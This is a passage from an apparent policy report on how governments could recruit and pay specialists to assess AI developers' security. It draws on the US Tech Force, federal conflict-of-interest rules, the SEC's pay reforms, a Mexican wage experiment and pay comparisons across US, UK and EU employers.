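It isn't clear how much stock Burns gave up, or whether he sold vested shares or forfeited unvested ones. If he forfeited them, he did so about seven months before Anthropic's listing. Other candidates can learn from his case that giving up shares doesn't remove political suspicion of a former employer. They might reasonably ask to stay on leave from the developer until the appointment is secure, which the government already allows in some cases.

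### Ways to lower the cost

The government can hire outside specialists for short periods or pay them more than usual. The table covers the main options, including a reserve that is still being planned.

| Route | Who can use it | Pay | Length | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Agencies across the government | Grade 14 for staff on leave from companies, about $144,000–$187,000 in Washington | One to two years | About 500 people by November 2026 |
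| Special government employee | Any agency | None, or a part-time salary | Up to 130 days a year | No 2026 total apparent |
| AI strategic reserve | National security agencies | Not yet clear | Called up when needed | No sign of any members |
| Highly qualified expert | Defense Department | Salary plus payments outside the usual range | Up to five years, with a possible sixth | No 2026 total apparent |
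| Critical position pay | Agencies with OPM's approval | Up to $253,100, or more with special approval | Subject to annual review | 25 people in 2025 |
| Exchanges | Defense Department for companies, most agencies for universities and nonprofits | The home employer pays some or all | Up to two years, renewable to four | No 2026 total apparent |

#### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. It had placed about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026, half the goal for its first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That was up from ten in May and about 60 in June. An Energy Department official complained of lengthy onboarding. A General Services Administration official wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency then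 temporarily put him on leave.

Most of these recruits would be too junior to lead an assessment. They mainly modernize government computer systems, though the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* argues that evaluating AI models would also suit the program. The Pentagon has its own version, War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). A new House bill would give technologists on these short appointments a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

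The experienced managers whom partner companies send to the Tech Force are more relevant. They take unpaid leave, become full-time federal employees and can return to their old jobs afterward. The partners include OpenAI and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that OPM was recruiting more than 100 such managers.

These managers can keep their unvested shares. A separate criminal law, section 209, bars outside payment for government work, and OPM asked the Justice Department whether shares that vest during government service count as such payment. The department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that they generally don't. In the case it considered, the company had awarded the shares earlier for ordinary work, and they would have vested the same way during other kinds of leave. The engineer in the example above would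 keep all 20,000 units by taking two years' leave under such a policy.

This solves OPM's recruitment problem much better than it would solve a regulator's. The lawyers assumed that employees would recuse themselves from anything affecting their company and would work on separate technology projects rather than policy. They also had in mind a large, publicly traded company with varied business, whereas OpenAI is still private, and they expressly set aside complications that might arise at start-ups.

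An assessor on leave from a developer would be subject to both criminal statutes. The Justice Department looks for an intentional, direct link between the outside pay and the government work. It considers, among other things, the agency's dealings with the company and the employee's power to influence decisions in the company's favor. Recusal largely removes the concern about influence. An assessor who didn't recuse would have the kind of influence that makes shares they continue to receive look like payment for their government work.

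Some ethics lawyers object to AI shareholdings even for ordinary Tech Force work. Richard Painter, who advised the White House under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time. Kupor, OPM's director, is confident that the government can handle these conflicts. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, from the watchdog group CREW, calls for an investigation into his own possible conflicts, but it is a complaint rather than a finding.

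#### Part-time experts and reserves

Special government employees can work up to 130 days a year and keep their main job. At the General Schedule ceiling, they would earn about $98,000 for 130 days. Section 209 doesn't apply to them, so a developer could keep paying their salary, but section 208 still bars them from working on that developer's case. They also can't get a certificate of divestiture. Special employees on advisory committees can get a more generous waiver if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. That waiver might allow a developer's engineer to advise on general standards, but it wouldn't cover an inspection team.

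A retired intelligence officer or an academic with no AI shares would be a much better fit. An agency could bring in a firmware specialist for a few weeks at each inspection, since no single person knows every kind of attack.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a Tech Force Reserve of such part-time employees, with $100 million for a pilot in the Defense Department. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a similar reserve of outside experts, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the order provides no money and a later president could cancel it. The group wants Congress to create a permanent reserve of experts who already hold clearances. That could spare a team of assessors a wait of several months for clearances, but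 members still employed by developers would have conflicts of interest.

#### Expert appointments and critical pay

The Defense Department can appoint highly qualified experts without following the usual hiring rules. Mahmood wants Congress to let other agencies each appoint up to 20 AI experts this way. Twenty would be enough for a good assessment team. But experts who left a developer to join would still forfeit their unvested shares, and section 208 would apply to any shares they kept.

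Critical position pay already covers civilian agencies and could close much of the gap in base pay. An agency can request it for a post that requires exceptional expertise and is critical to an important mission. Under OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), a rule issued in August, the normal maximum is $253,100, and OPM's director can approve more if market data justify it. In May, President Trump authorized up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people working on national security investments. That $400,000 limit is only $5,000 below Anthropic's minimum salary for its Security Labs.

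Agencies have hardly used this authority. In 2025, OPM allowed it for 65 posts, but only 25 people received it. The law permits 800 posts at a time, so the 400 investment posts and the earlier 65 would leave room for 335 more. An agency with the money and a mandate to inspect developers could ask for 20 of them without waiting for Congress.

The higher salary wouldn't be secure, because the new rule lets an agency reduce or end critical pay and gives the employee no right to appeal. Critical pay alone also doesn't address shareholdings. For the investment staff, OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) describes combining it with the Tech Force's leave arrangement, so recruits can earn the higher salary and keep their deferred pay. An assessor on those terms would give up very little by joining the government, but would have a financial stake in the companies under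 inspection.

#### Exchanges

Under the Defense Department's personnel exchange with industry, the company keeps paying the employee it lends, and the employee is subject to federal conflict-of-interest rules. The law also denies the employee access to other firms' trade secrets or other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to the company. An engineer lent by one AI developer therefore couldn't study a rival's network.

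Exchanges with universities and nonprofits are more promising. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a specialist and share the cost with the home institution. A professor of hardware security or a researcher at a government-sponsored laboratory can return to the same job afterward, and has no developer shares to forfeit unless they also consult for a developer. These specialists may never have defended model weights, but they could work alongside a few former developer employees who had sold their shares.

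### Do pay and share rules keep experts away?

Mahmood, who wrote for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that federal pay ceilings, slow hiring and the need to sell shares deter AI experts. He compares the ceilings with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, which appears to include equity. He thinks faster hiring makes it easier to choose a candidate, but that attracting good ones is harder. Kupor makes a similar argument about shares in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), writing that nearly anyone the government wanted from industry would have substantial deferred pay, and that requiring them to forfeit it would be "unworkable."

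Others argue that interesting work and a quick job offer can make up for lower pay. The Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, about 70 for every engineer it had placed by November. For early-career jobs, then, the government seems to lack the staff and procedures to process applicants. The Institute for Law & AI recommends interim clearances, dedicated funding and better matching of candidates to agencies. The AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill from December 2025, would help agencies judge applicants' AI skills. It does not appear to have become law, and it addresses hiring rather than shareholdings.

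But most early-career applicants have few shares to lose. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty over conflict rules may matter most for senior managers, whose deferred pay is largest.

The best available test is whether those managers joined once the government let them keep their shares. By early June, three months after the Justice Department's opinion, OPM reported that it had brought in only one technologist directly from a partner company. Three months is a short time, and more may have joined since, but the slow start suggests that letting people keep their shares wasn't enough on its own. A developer also has to spare an experienced engineer for a year or two, and the engineer has to accept a federal salary.

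## US financial regulators and the evidence on whether higher pay works

Congress lets US financial regulators set their own pay scales because they had trouble recruiting and keeping staff on ordinary federal salaries. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could pay its staff up to $289,400, about 48 percent more than that year's General Schedule ceiling. Higher pay seems to attract better applicants and probably helps keep them. But far more people can do the jobs this evidence comes from than can judge an AI developer's defenses.

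### Leaving the General Schedule

Savings bank regulators were paid above federal limits before the law allowed it. In September 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal* reported that GAO had found more than 500 of them illegally exempt from the limits. Their agency had set up three subsidiaries, two of them specifically to get around the limits. Top executives there earned six-figure salaries when the civil service maximum was $75,500.

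In August 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a law that made higher pay legitimate at six banking regulators. It requires them to tell each other and Congress what they pay, and to "seek to maintain comparability", so that they don't compete for the same employees. Two of the six started new pay programs in January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991). Congress extended similar rules to a housing finance regulator in 1992, and to the SEC and the futures regulator in 2002.

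Comparability is a loose requirement. The agencies hire consultants to survey each other's pay and benefits, then adjust their own, but GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) found that salary ranges for similar jobs still varied. Agency officials said they had never meant to offer identical packages. The SEC also has to seek comparability with the banking regulators, but they don't have to respond when the SEC raises its pay.

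### The SEC's staffing crisis

In the 1990s, the SEC still paid its staff on the General Schedule, and they left at a much higher rate than other federal employees. The figures below are from *Pay Parity Implementation*, the plan the SEC sent to Congress in March 2002.

| Fiscal year | Turnover, all SEC staff | Turnover, all federal staff | Turnover, SEC attorneys | Turnover, all federal attorneys |
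|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 1997 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 6.6% |

The SEC also struggled to hire. In the fall of 2001 it interviewed almost 500 law students and considered about a third of them highly attractive candidates. About half of those declined a second interview, and more students turned down a job offer than accepted one.

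Pay was probably the main reason people left the SEC. For its September 2001 report *Securities and Exchange Commission*, GAO surveyed 1,380 current and 336 former SEC attorneys, accountants and examiners, and an overwhelming majority gave pay as the primary reason for leaving. People who left for more money may find it easier to cite pay than a bad manager, but the comparison with other regulators also suggests that pay mattered. Those regulators paid up to 40 percent more for similar work, and their turnover was at or slightly below the federal average. NTEU's *Statement to Senate Banking Committee* put turnover at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a banking regulator, below 5 percent a year, though NTEU, the employees' union, was campaigning for higher SEC pay.

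The SEC had already tried or considered most of the smaller remedies that agencies now suggest for AI specialists. In 1992 it got permission to pay experienced attorneys and accountants about 10 percent extra. Turnover fell for a while, but staff on the special rates couldn't receive the locality raises that began in 1994, so their advantage shrank every year. The SEC also paid retention allowances of 5 to 20 percent, but 20 recipients still left between 1999 and 2001. It never applied for critical position pay, because it believed that a candidate practically had to be a Nobel laureate to qualify. It rejected wide pay bands because many of its staff were already near the pay ceiling. NIST's testing center has the same problem with its bands today.

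The SEC's 2002 plan was fairly modest. The agency would raise pay in Washington by at least 8 percent, give supervisors about 6 percent more than the staff they supervised, and replace automatic raises with merit raises. It didn't try to match law firms, which were offering departing attorneys $185,000 to $250,000. The SEC expected to lose some people to salaries like those, but wanted to keep those who would stay for a competitive government salary.

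Even this cost an estimated $76 million a year, and the White House at first left the money out of its budget. Meanwhile, staff shortages were delaying guidance and reviews of rules, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002).

The SEC estimated that new staff were at most 50 percent productive at the end of their first year and 80 percent at the end of their second. If productivity starts at zero, rises steadily between those points and reaches 100 percent after three years, someone who leaves after two years has done the equivalent of 0.9 years' full work. Three such people in a row would do 2.7 years' work in six years, while one person who stayed for all six would do 4.8. An experienced assessor would learn faster than a law graduate, but the calculation suggests that the UK institute's 24-month appointments and the EU's one-year contracts lose a lot of work while new staff learn the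 job.

### Results of the pay reform

GAO repeated its survey of SEC staff in March and April 2004, after the raise (GAO, *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey*, 2004). Employees were more satisfied with both their pay and their jobs than in 2001, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004).

The reform's effect on turnover is harder to measure because turnover had dropped before the new pay scale existed. Among SEC attorneys, it fell from 17.5 to 9.9 percent in fiscal year 2001. The SEC attributed part of the drop to special pay rates introduced that March, but the stock market had also slumped, and law firms presumably had less work to offer. Comparing turnover in the late 1990s with turnover after 2002 would therefore overstate the pay scale's effect.

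Higher pay didn't fix the SEC's slow hiring, so in 2003 Congress passed another law letting the agency hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competitive procedures. In 2007 GAO found that the SEC lacked clear criteria for setting employees' merit raises, which ranged from zero to 4.41 percent.

GAO's data on departures also show the limits of matching other regulators' pay. Between 1990 and 2006, not counting retirements, 15,627 people resigned from or moved out of the nine financial regulators in the data, and 86 percent of them left the federal government. At most 8 percent of those leaving in any year went to another financial regulator. Some officials credited the comparability rules for how few made that move. But the low share also suggests that the SEC's main competitor was always the private sector, and that the banking regulators' salaries mattered mostly as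 proof that the government could pay more.

### Current salaries

The SEC's *Compensation Overview* gives its 2025 scale. The salaries below add the locality payment and apply the cap.

| SEC grade | General Schedule grade it replaced | Washington, 2025 | San Francisco, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14, non-supervisory | $151,597–$256,833 | $165,632–$280,610 |
| 16 | 15, non-supervisory | $173,127–$289,400 | $189,155–$289,400 |
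| 17 | 15, supervisory | $183,515–$289,400 | $200,505–$289,400 |

Senior officers could earn up to $318,642. The highest 2026 salary for ordinary senior executives is $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026).

An AI regulator with this pay scale could compete for some of the people it needs. The cap is within the range OpenAI advertises for infrastructure security engineers and near the top of Anthropic's range for an insider risk investigator, but well below the $405,000 minimum for Anthropic's Security Labs. Recruits also rarely start at the top of their grade, because the SEC sets starting salaries mainly by years of experience. That would favor former bank examiners with long careers over highly talented hackers in their twenties.

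Good pay hasn't protected the SEC from political cuts. In 2025 it offered employees $50,000 to leave, and its workforce shrank by about 15 percent.

### The Mexican experiment

The effect of pay at the SEC can't be separated from everything else that changed at the time. To isolate it, a government would have to offer different salaries at random, as Mexico did in 2011 when it recruited 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied that recruitment.

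The government advertised the job at 106 sites. Of these, 65 chosen at random offered 5,000 pesos a month, and the other 41 offered 3,750. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation. The government then drew names at random from those who met a minimum score, so recruiters' preferences couldn't distort the results.

| Outcome | Effect of offering 33 percent more |
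|---|---|
| Applicants per site | About 26 percent more, but not statistically significant |
| Applicants' previous earnings | About 820 pesos a month higher |
| Reasoning test | 0.19 standard deviations higher |
| Public service motivation | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Share of selected candidates who took the job | 58 percent instead of 43 percent |

The experiment found no sign, on its main measure of motivation, that high salaries attract people who care only about money, a worry governments sometimes have. However, applicants at the better-paid sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year.

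Few candidates turned the job down outright at either salary. Most of the difference in acceptance came from people the government couldn't reach when it called three or four weeks after the exam. Some had probably found other work or lost interest. A regulator that takes months to make an offer should expect to lose candidates in the same way.

Higher pay also made up for unattractive locations. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometers to the workplace cut the job acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher wage distance made almost no difference, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator in Brussels or Washington that wants to hire engineers from San Francisco.

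The researchers didn't test whether the better applicants did better work. An experiment in Zambia did, although it varied how the government presented a health job, not how much the job paid. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* found that people attracted by a civil service career were more skilled and ambitious than those attracted by doing good. They also delivered more services and achieved better health outcomes. An assessor's job with no prospect of promotion may therefore put off some of the best candidates, whatever it pays.

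### Pay gaps by education

Federal pay is furthest behind private-sector pay for the most educated staff. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that federal workers with a professional degree or doctorate earned about 29 percent less than similar private-sector workers, while those with no more than a high school education earned about 17 percent more. Including benefits narrowed the gap for the most educated group to about 22 percent. Raising everyone's pay to recruit specialists would therefore be wasteful, and the SEC was sensible to give its largest increases to attorneys, accountants and examiners.

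However, education is a poor measure of skill in breaking into networks. A self-taught expert with only a bachelor's degree would count as a worker whose federal pay is roughly competitive, even if an AI developer would pay twice as much.

### The revolving door

Regulators who hope to work in industry could have reason to go easy on companies that might hire them, but also to be tough, because a demanding investigation shows a future employer how skilled they are. Researchers have found evidence of both.

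The best evidence for the second view comes from the SEC. A 2015 paper by DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues had, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used the published résumés of banking regulators and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks were hiring them as a reward for leniency. They also found that regulators' stays had become shorter over time, especially among the more educated.

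The best evidence for the first view is Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that many federal employees kept their salaries just below the level at which restrictions on later employment begin. In the agencies most exposed to well-paid industries, about a third of regulators seemed to give up roughly 5 percent of their potential pay to stay below that level, and they issued fewer and less costly rules. The restrictions began at $197,220 in 2026, so an agency that raised an assessor's basic pay above that would also make the job less attractive to someone planning to move to a developer.

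Assessors' incentives would probably be closer to patent examiners' than to SEC lawyers'. Law firms can see an SEC lawyer win a case in open court, but an assessor's findings would mostly stay confidential, and the developer under assessment would be best placed to notice good work. The developer might well want to hire someone who had found a serious weakness in its network. It would be less inclined to hire someone who had concluded that its defenses as a whole were inadequate and delayed a new model. A regulator could reduce the temptation to be lenient by having two assessors reach their conclusions separately, or by assigning assessors to companies they don't want to join.

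### Other reasons to take the job

Some people turn down developers' money. Frazier and Bharat Chandar write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that universities are losing the people society needs to govern AI. An academic at New York University told Fortune that he put his commitments there ahead of "many" industry offers (*AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages*, 2025). AI researchers who move permanently from universities to industry earn 63 percent more than similar people who change jobs within academia, but publish 65 percent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

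Others leave developers on principle. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, has since called for slower AI development (Grayson 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). Working for a regulator might appeal to him, but less to Alex Turner, who resigned after opposing his employer's AI deal with the Pentagon (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). People who leave a company over its military contracts may not want to work for a government, especially in a job that requires a security clearance.

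The most famous refusals of high pay show very little about public service. Andrew Tulloch and his colleagues at the start-up Thinking Machines turned down enormous offers from Meta in 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*. But they were choosing between AI companies, and Tulloch joined Meta a couple of months later. Some researchers also worry that they will earn less for their skills as AI takes over more of the work, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). These researchers may put off public service to earn as much as possible first, although the regulator needs them now.

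None of these people specializes in protecting model weights. Their choices suggest that a minority of experts will accept much lower pay for work they believe in, but don't indicate how large that minority is among professional hardware hackers.

### Would higher pay bring in security assessors?

Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent higher wage let the Mexican government hire about 2 percent more people. If that held for security assessors, raising the maximum salary from $197,200 to $289,400 would roughly double the number a regulator could recruit.

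The Mexican result probably wouldn't hold for highly paid engineers. The Mexican applicants were 27 on average, and only 14 percent had a job. Their previous earnings averaged 4,276 pesos, between the two wages on offer, so the higher wage was a raise for many of them. An engineer who earns $405,000 plus shares would take a pay cut at either $197,200 or $289,400. Higher pay would make more difference to people who now earn between those two figures, such as senior contractors, bank security staff and some of the developers' lower-paid investigators.

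The SEC could also hire from a much larger labor market. It hired more than 450 people a year around 2000, many of them ordinary law graduates and accountants whom it trained itself. A regulator can't easily train people in how states break into networks, because much of that knowledge is secret. A team of 30 assessors with the same turnover rate as SEC attorneys in 2000 would lose about five people a year, and one of them might be its only expert in server hardware.

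Because so few specialists have security clearances, a well-paid AI regulator might recruit mostly from the National Security Agency, CISA and the armed forces. The regulator would have competent assessors, but the agencies that track state attackers would have fewer people for that work. Congress wrote the pay comparability rules in 1989 to stop banking regulators from competing for each other's staff. A similar rule for cyber specialists would require raising pay at much larger agencies too, which would cost far more than the salaries of a few dozen assessors.

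## One specialist's options compared

Suppose a specialist has spent ten years breaking into foreign networks for a government and holds a top-level clearance (TS/SCI in the US, Developed Vetting in Britain or the equivalent in an EU country). The specialist is single and owns no developer shares. A frontier developer would pay roughly twice as much cash as the American and British alternatives, and more than four times as much as the EU AI Office. Equity would widen the gap. But no one person could choose among all the offers below, because the public bodies recruit from different groups.

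### The offers

The table shows annual pay before tax in US dollars, assuming exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro on December 5, 2026.

| Employer | Base pay | Other cash | Equity | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS talent system | $141,000–$178,000 | One hiring bonus of up to $36,000 | None | Federal pension and matched savings |
| US testing center | $169,000–$197,000 | None advertised | None | Federal pension and matched savings |
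| UK AI Security Institute | $99,000 | Technical allowance of $63,000–$76,000 | None | Employer contributes $29,000 |
| EU AI Office | $69,000 | Expatriation allowance of $11,000 | None | EU pension scheme |
| Cleared contractor | $150,000–$200,000 | Included in base pay | Usually none | Usually a savings plan |
| Frontier developer | $300,000–$405,000 | Possible incentive pay | About $250,000 | Usually a savings plan |

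DHS can legally pay up to $379,650 but would probably offer much less. In DHS's *Career Level Guide* (2025), a specialist with at least eight years' experience typically starts at $128,400 to $161,500, plus 10 percent in Washington. The next level, at $153,100 to $194,500, normally requires 12 years. DHS's *Career Tracks* page, which has slightly newer figures, reserves higher salaries for "widely recognized" experts and industry leaders, in limited circumstances. A typical recruit with ten years' experience would therefore start below the General Schedule ceiling. The testing center could pay the same person more, if it were hiring.

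The British figures are for Level 6, the highest level the AI Security Institute offered in one advertisement for a cybersecurity researcher. Its cyber team's November invitation also included Level 7, at £145,000.

At the EU AI Office, the specialist would start at grade 14, on the same basic salary as someone with five years' experience. According to the jobs website euemployment.eu, a contract agent needs 17 years' experience to start at grade 16, which pays €6,445 a month instead of €5,034. An agent who reaches 17 years while in the job isn't promoted automatically.

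The contractor's salary is an estimate. In the ClearanceJobs survey, cleared software specialists average about $155,000 and senior cleared IT staff about $147,000. Someone with ten years of offensive cyber work could probably earn more than either.

The developer's range combines two Anthropic jobs that suit this background. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* pays $300,000 to $320,000 to someone who can imitate advanced attackers against the company's cloud systems and physical servers. Experience at an organization that had to defend against states is an advantage. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) pays $320,000 to $405,000 for finding weaknesses in firmware and in the hardware that proves a machine hasn't been tampered with. A specialist who had only attacked networks might not qualify for the hardware job.

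The equity figure is the least reliable in the table. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries* gives self-reported stock of $250,000 a year for a senior software engineer and $426,404 for a lead engineer, each with a base salary of $320,000. Neither job is in security, and the site last updated the figures in April 2026, seven months before Anthropic's listing.

The terms differ as much as the money. The starting times below are estimates, except where a post is closed.

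| Employer | Contract length | Main entry conditions | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS talent system | Continuing or renewable, with three years' probation | US citizen or national, skills tests, clearance for many posts | Several months |
| US testing center | Up to four years, possibly with a one-year trial | US citizen, current TS/SCI, suitable degree | No vacancies at the end of September 2026 |
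| UK AI Security Institute | Often 24 months | Basic checks, with residence rules for higher vetting | Weeks, or months if new vetting is needed |
| EU AI Office | One year, extendable to six in total | EU citizen, two EU languages, multiple-choice test | During 2027, for people who applied by September 8 |
| Cleared contractor | Depends on the government contract | Usually a US citizen with a current clearance | Weeks |
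| Frontier developer | No fixed end, with equity vesting over about four years | Technical interviews, right to work or a visa | Weeks to a few months |

### Equity, tax, pensions and job security

The next table uses the middle of each cash range and leaves out DHS's one-time bonus.

| Employer | Annual cash | Developer's cash as a multiple | Developer's cash and equity as a multiple | Cash after tax |
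|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $352,500 | 1.0 | 1.7 | $212,000 |
| US testing center | $183,200 | 1.9 | 3.3 | $128,000 |
| Cleared contractor | $175,000 | 2.0 | 3.4 | $123,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $169,000 | 2.1 | 3.6 | $105,000 |
| DHS talent system | $159,400 | 2.2 | 3.8 | $112,000 |
| EU AI Office | $80,600 | 4.4 | 7.5 | $73,000 |

The developer ranks first and the EU AI Office last under any reasonable assumptions. The four employers in between are too close to rank with confidence. If the pound rose by 10 percent, for example, the British institute would move ahead of the US center.

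The after-tax figures assume that tax and social contributions take 30 percent of pay around Washington, 38 percent in London and 40 percent in California. For Brussels, the estimates on euemployment.eu imply about 9 percent. After tax, pay at the British institute falls below pay at DHS. The developer pays 4.4 times as much as the EU AI Office before tax and 2.9 times as much after tax, or about $139,000 more a year in take-home pay.

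Pensions matter less here than in a civil service career because the contracts are short. A federal pension normally requires five years of civilian service, one year more than the US center's maximum appointment. An EU pension normally requires ten years, and a contract agent can stay for only six, but can transfer the accumulated value on leaving. The British scheme normally requires two years, the length of many of the institute's appointments. A specialist who had already worked as a civilian for the same government could usually count those years, so the pension is worth more to someone moving from an intelligence agency than to someone coming from a developer.

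A cautious specialist might well prefer the contractor to all four public bodies. Contracts end, but a worker with a current clearance can move to another contractor quickly. DHS offers the best chance of a permanent public job, but it can dismiss a recruit more easily during the first three years. The EU AI Office offers the least job security and the lowest pay. A job at an AI developer has no end date, but a specialist who loses it early also loses unvested equity.

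### Who can accept which offer

A US security clearance makes an American valuable to contractors, but it doesn't count as British or EU vetting. Citizenship and residence rules also exclude many people, regardless of skill.

An American with TS/SCI could realistically choose among a contractor, a developer and DHS. The testing center would be a fourth choice if it reopened the cyber post. NIST required a drug test for that job and a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting, so it would learn early about any shares the specialist held in a developer. The EU AI Office does not hire Americans who lack an EU nationality.

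The UK's AI Security Institute might hire an American, but only for some of its work. The institute says in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting at least ten. One of the institute's job advertisements, which IT Jobs Watch reproduced, required Security Check and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. An American could test models in London within months, but might wait a decade for regular access to Britain's most sensitive intelligence on state attackers. US law also bars some former intelligence staff from doing security work for a foreign government until 30 months after they leave.

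A British citizen with Developed Vetting could join the institute and use that clearance, or stay with an intelligence agency or a British defense contractor. DHS and the US center require US citizenship or nationality, and most American cleared work requires citizenship. Since Brexit, the EU AI Office has also been closed to British citizens who don't hold an EU nationality. The specialist could join a developer in London or try to move to California. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it can't get them for every job and every candidate.

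An EU citizen from, say, the Dutch or Estonian military could apply to the AI Office when it next recruits, to a national agency, to a developer, or for unclassified work at the UK institute. The institute pays about twice as much as the Office before tax and about 40 percent more after tax. This gap is a serious problem for the Office because it can recruit only EU citizens, and Britain will take many of the same people.

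An Irish citizen who has lived in Britain for ten years might have the widest choice of public jobs, since they could be eligible for both the EU AI Office and the more sensitive British posts. They still couldn't join DHS or the US center.

Of the six employers, only the frontier developer and the UK institute could realistically hire all three nationals, though residence rules would limit the work the institute could give to newcomers to Britain. The developer pays about twice as much cash as the institute. Washington and Brussels both compete for staff with the same few companies but hardly with each other, so a raise in one capital would do little harm to recruitment in the other.

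### Similar workarounds, different obstacles

The American and British systems both depend on exceptions to ordinary pay rules. The EU's main workaround is to hire contract agents, which avoids its limit on posts but makes no special provision for scarce skills.

These exceptions can leave managers earning less than their staff. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised the UK institute's director post at £100,000, which is £45,000 less than a Level 7 specialist earns. The director's pension contribution was larger, because it was based on the whole salary, but the Level 7 package would still be worth about £38,000 a year more. A government that wants to pay market rates for technical skills has to accept this or raise its managers' pay.

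Senior jobs have been hard to fill or keep filled. Examples are the EU's lead scientific adviser and the director of the US center, a job two people each held only briefly. Pay doesn't seem to have been the main reason in either case. In London, the director's salary may have put off candidates, but there is no good evidence either way.

The main obstacle to hiring this specialist differs by capital. Washington has few secure openings, London offers short appointments, and Brussels pays too little.

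### What a team of twenty would cost

Twenty assessors at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year in salaries. Benefits, travel, secure offices and equipment could plausibly add another $4 million. The table compares the cost with the US center's $10 million appropriation for fiscal year 2026.

| Salary per assessor | Salaries for 20 | With 50 percent overheads | Total as a share of $10 million |
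|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule ceiling) | $3.9 million | $5.9 million | 59% |
| $292,300 (Vice President's pay) | $5.8 million | $8.8 million | 88% |
| $400,000 | $8.0 million | $12.0 million | 120% |

The center couldn't afford the most expensive team even if it stopped testing models, and it would struggle to pay for the cheapest one alongside its existing work.

The team's $12 million cost is trivial for the government as a whole or for the developers. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), or about $16 million a day, which is more than the whole team would cost. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

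Developers could therefore easily pay for their own supervision. If six of them split the $12 million equally, each would pay $2 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's cash flow for those six months. US banking regulators already charge the banks they supervise, and the draft Great American AI Act would let the testing center charge large developers.

The EU charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, but caps each provider's fee at 0.05 percent of worldwide annual net income. With a similar cap on the assessors' fee, Anthropic could owe nothing. Mowshowitz explains that the company reported a loss of about $80 billion because its rising share price increased the value of notes on its books, even though the business was bringing in cash. A flat fee, or one based on revenue or computing power, would avoid this problem. Congress or another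 legislature could also set the fee and the team's budget for several years at a time, so that a developer unhappy with an inspection couldn't threaten the assessors' salaries.
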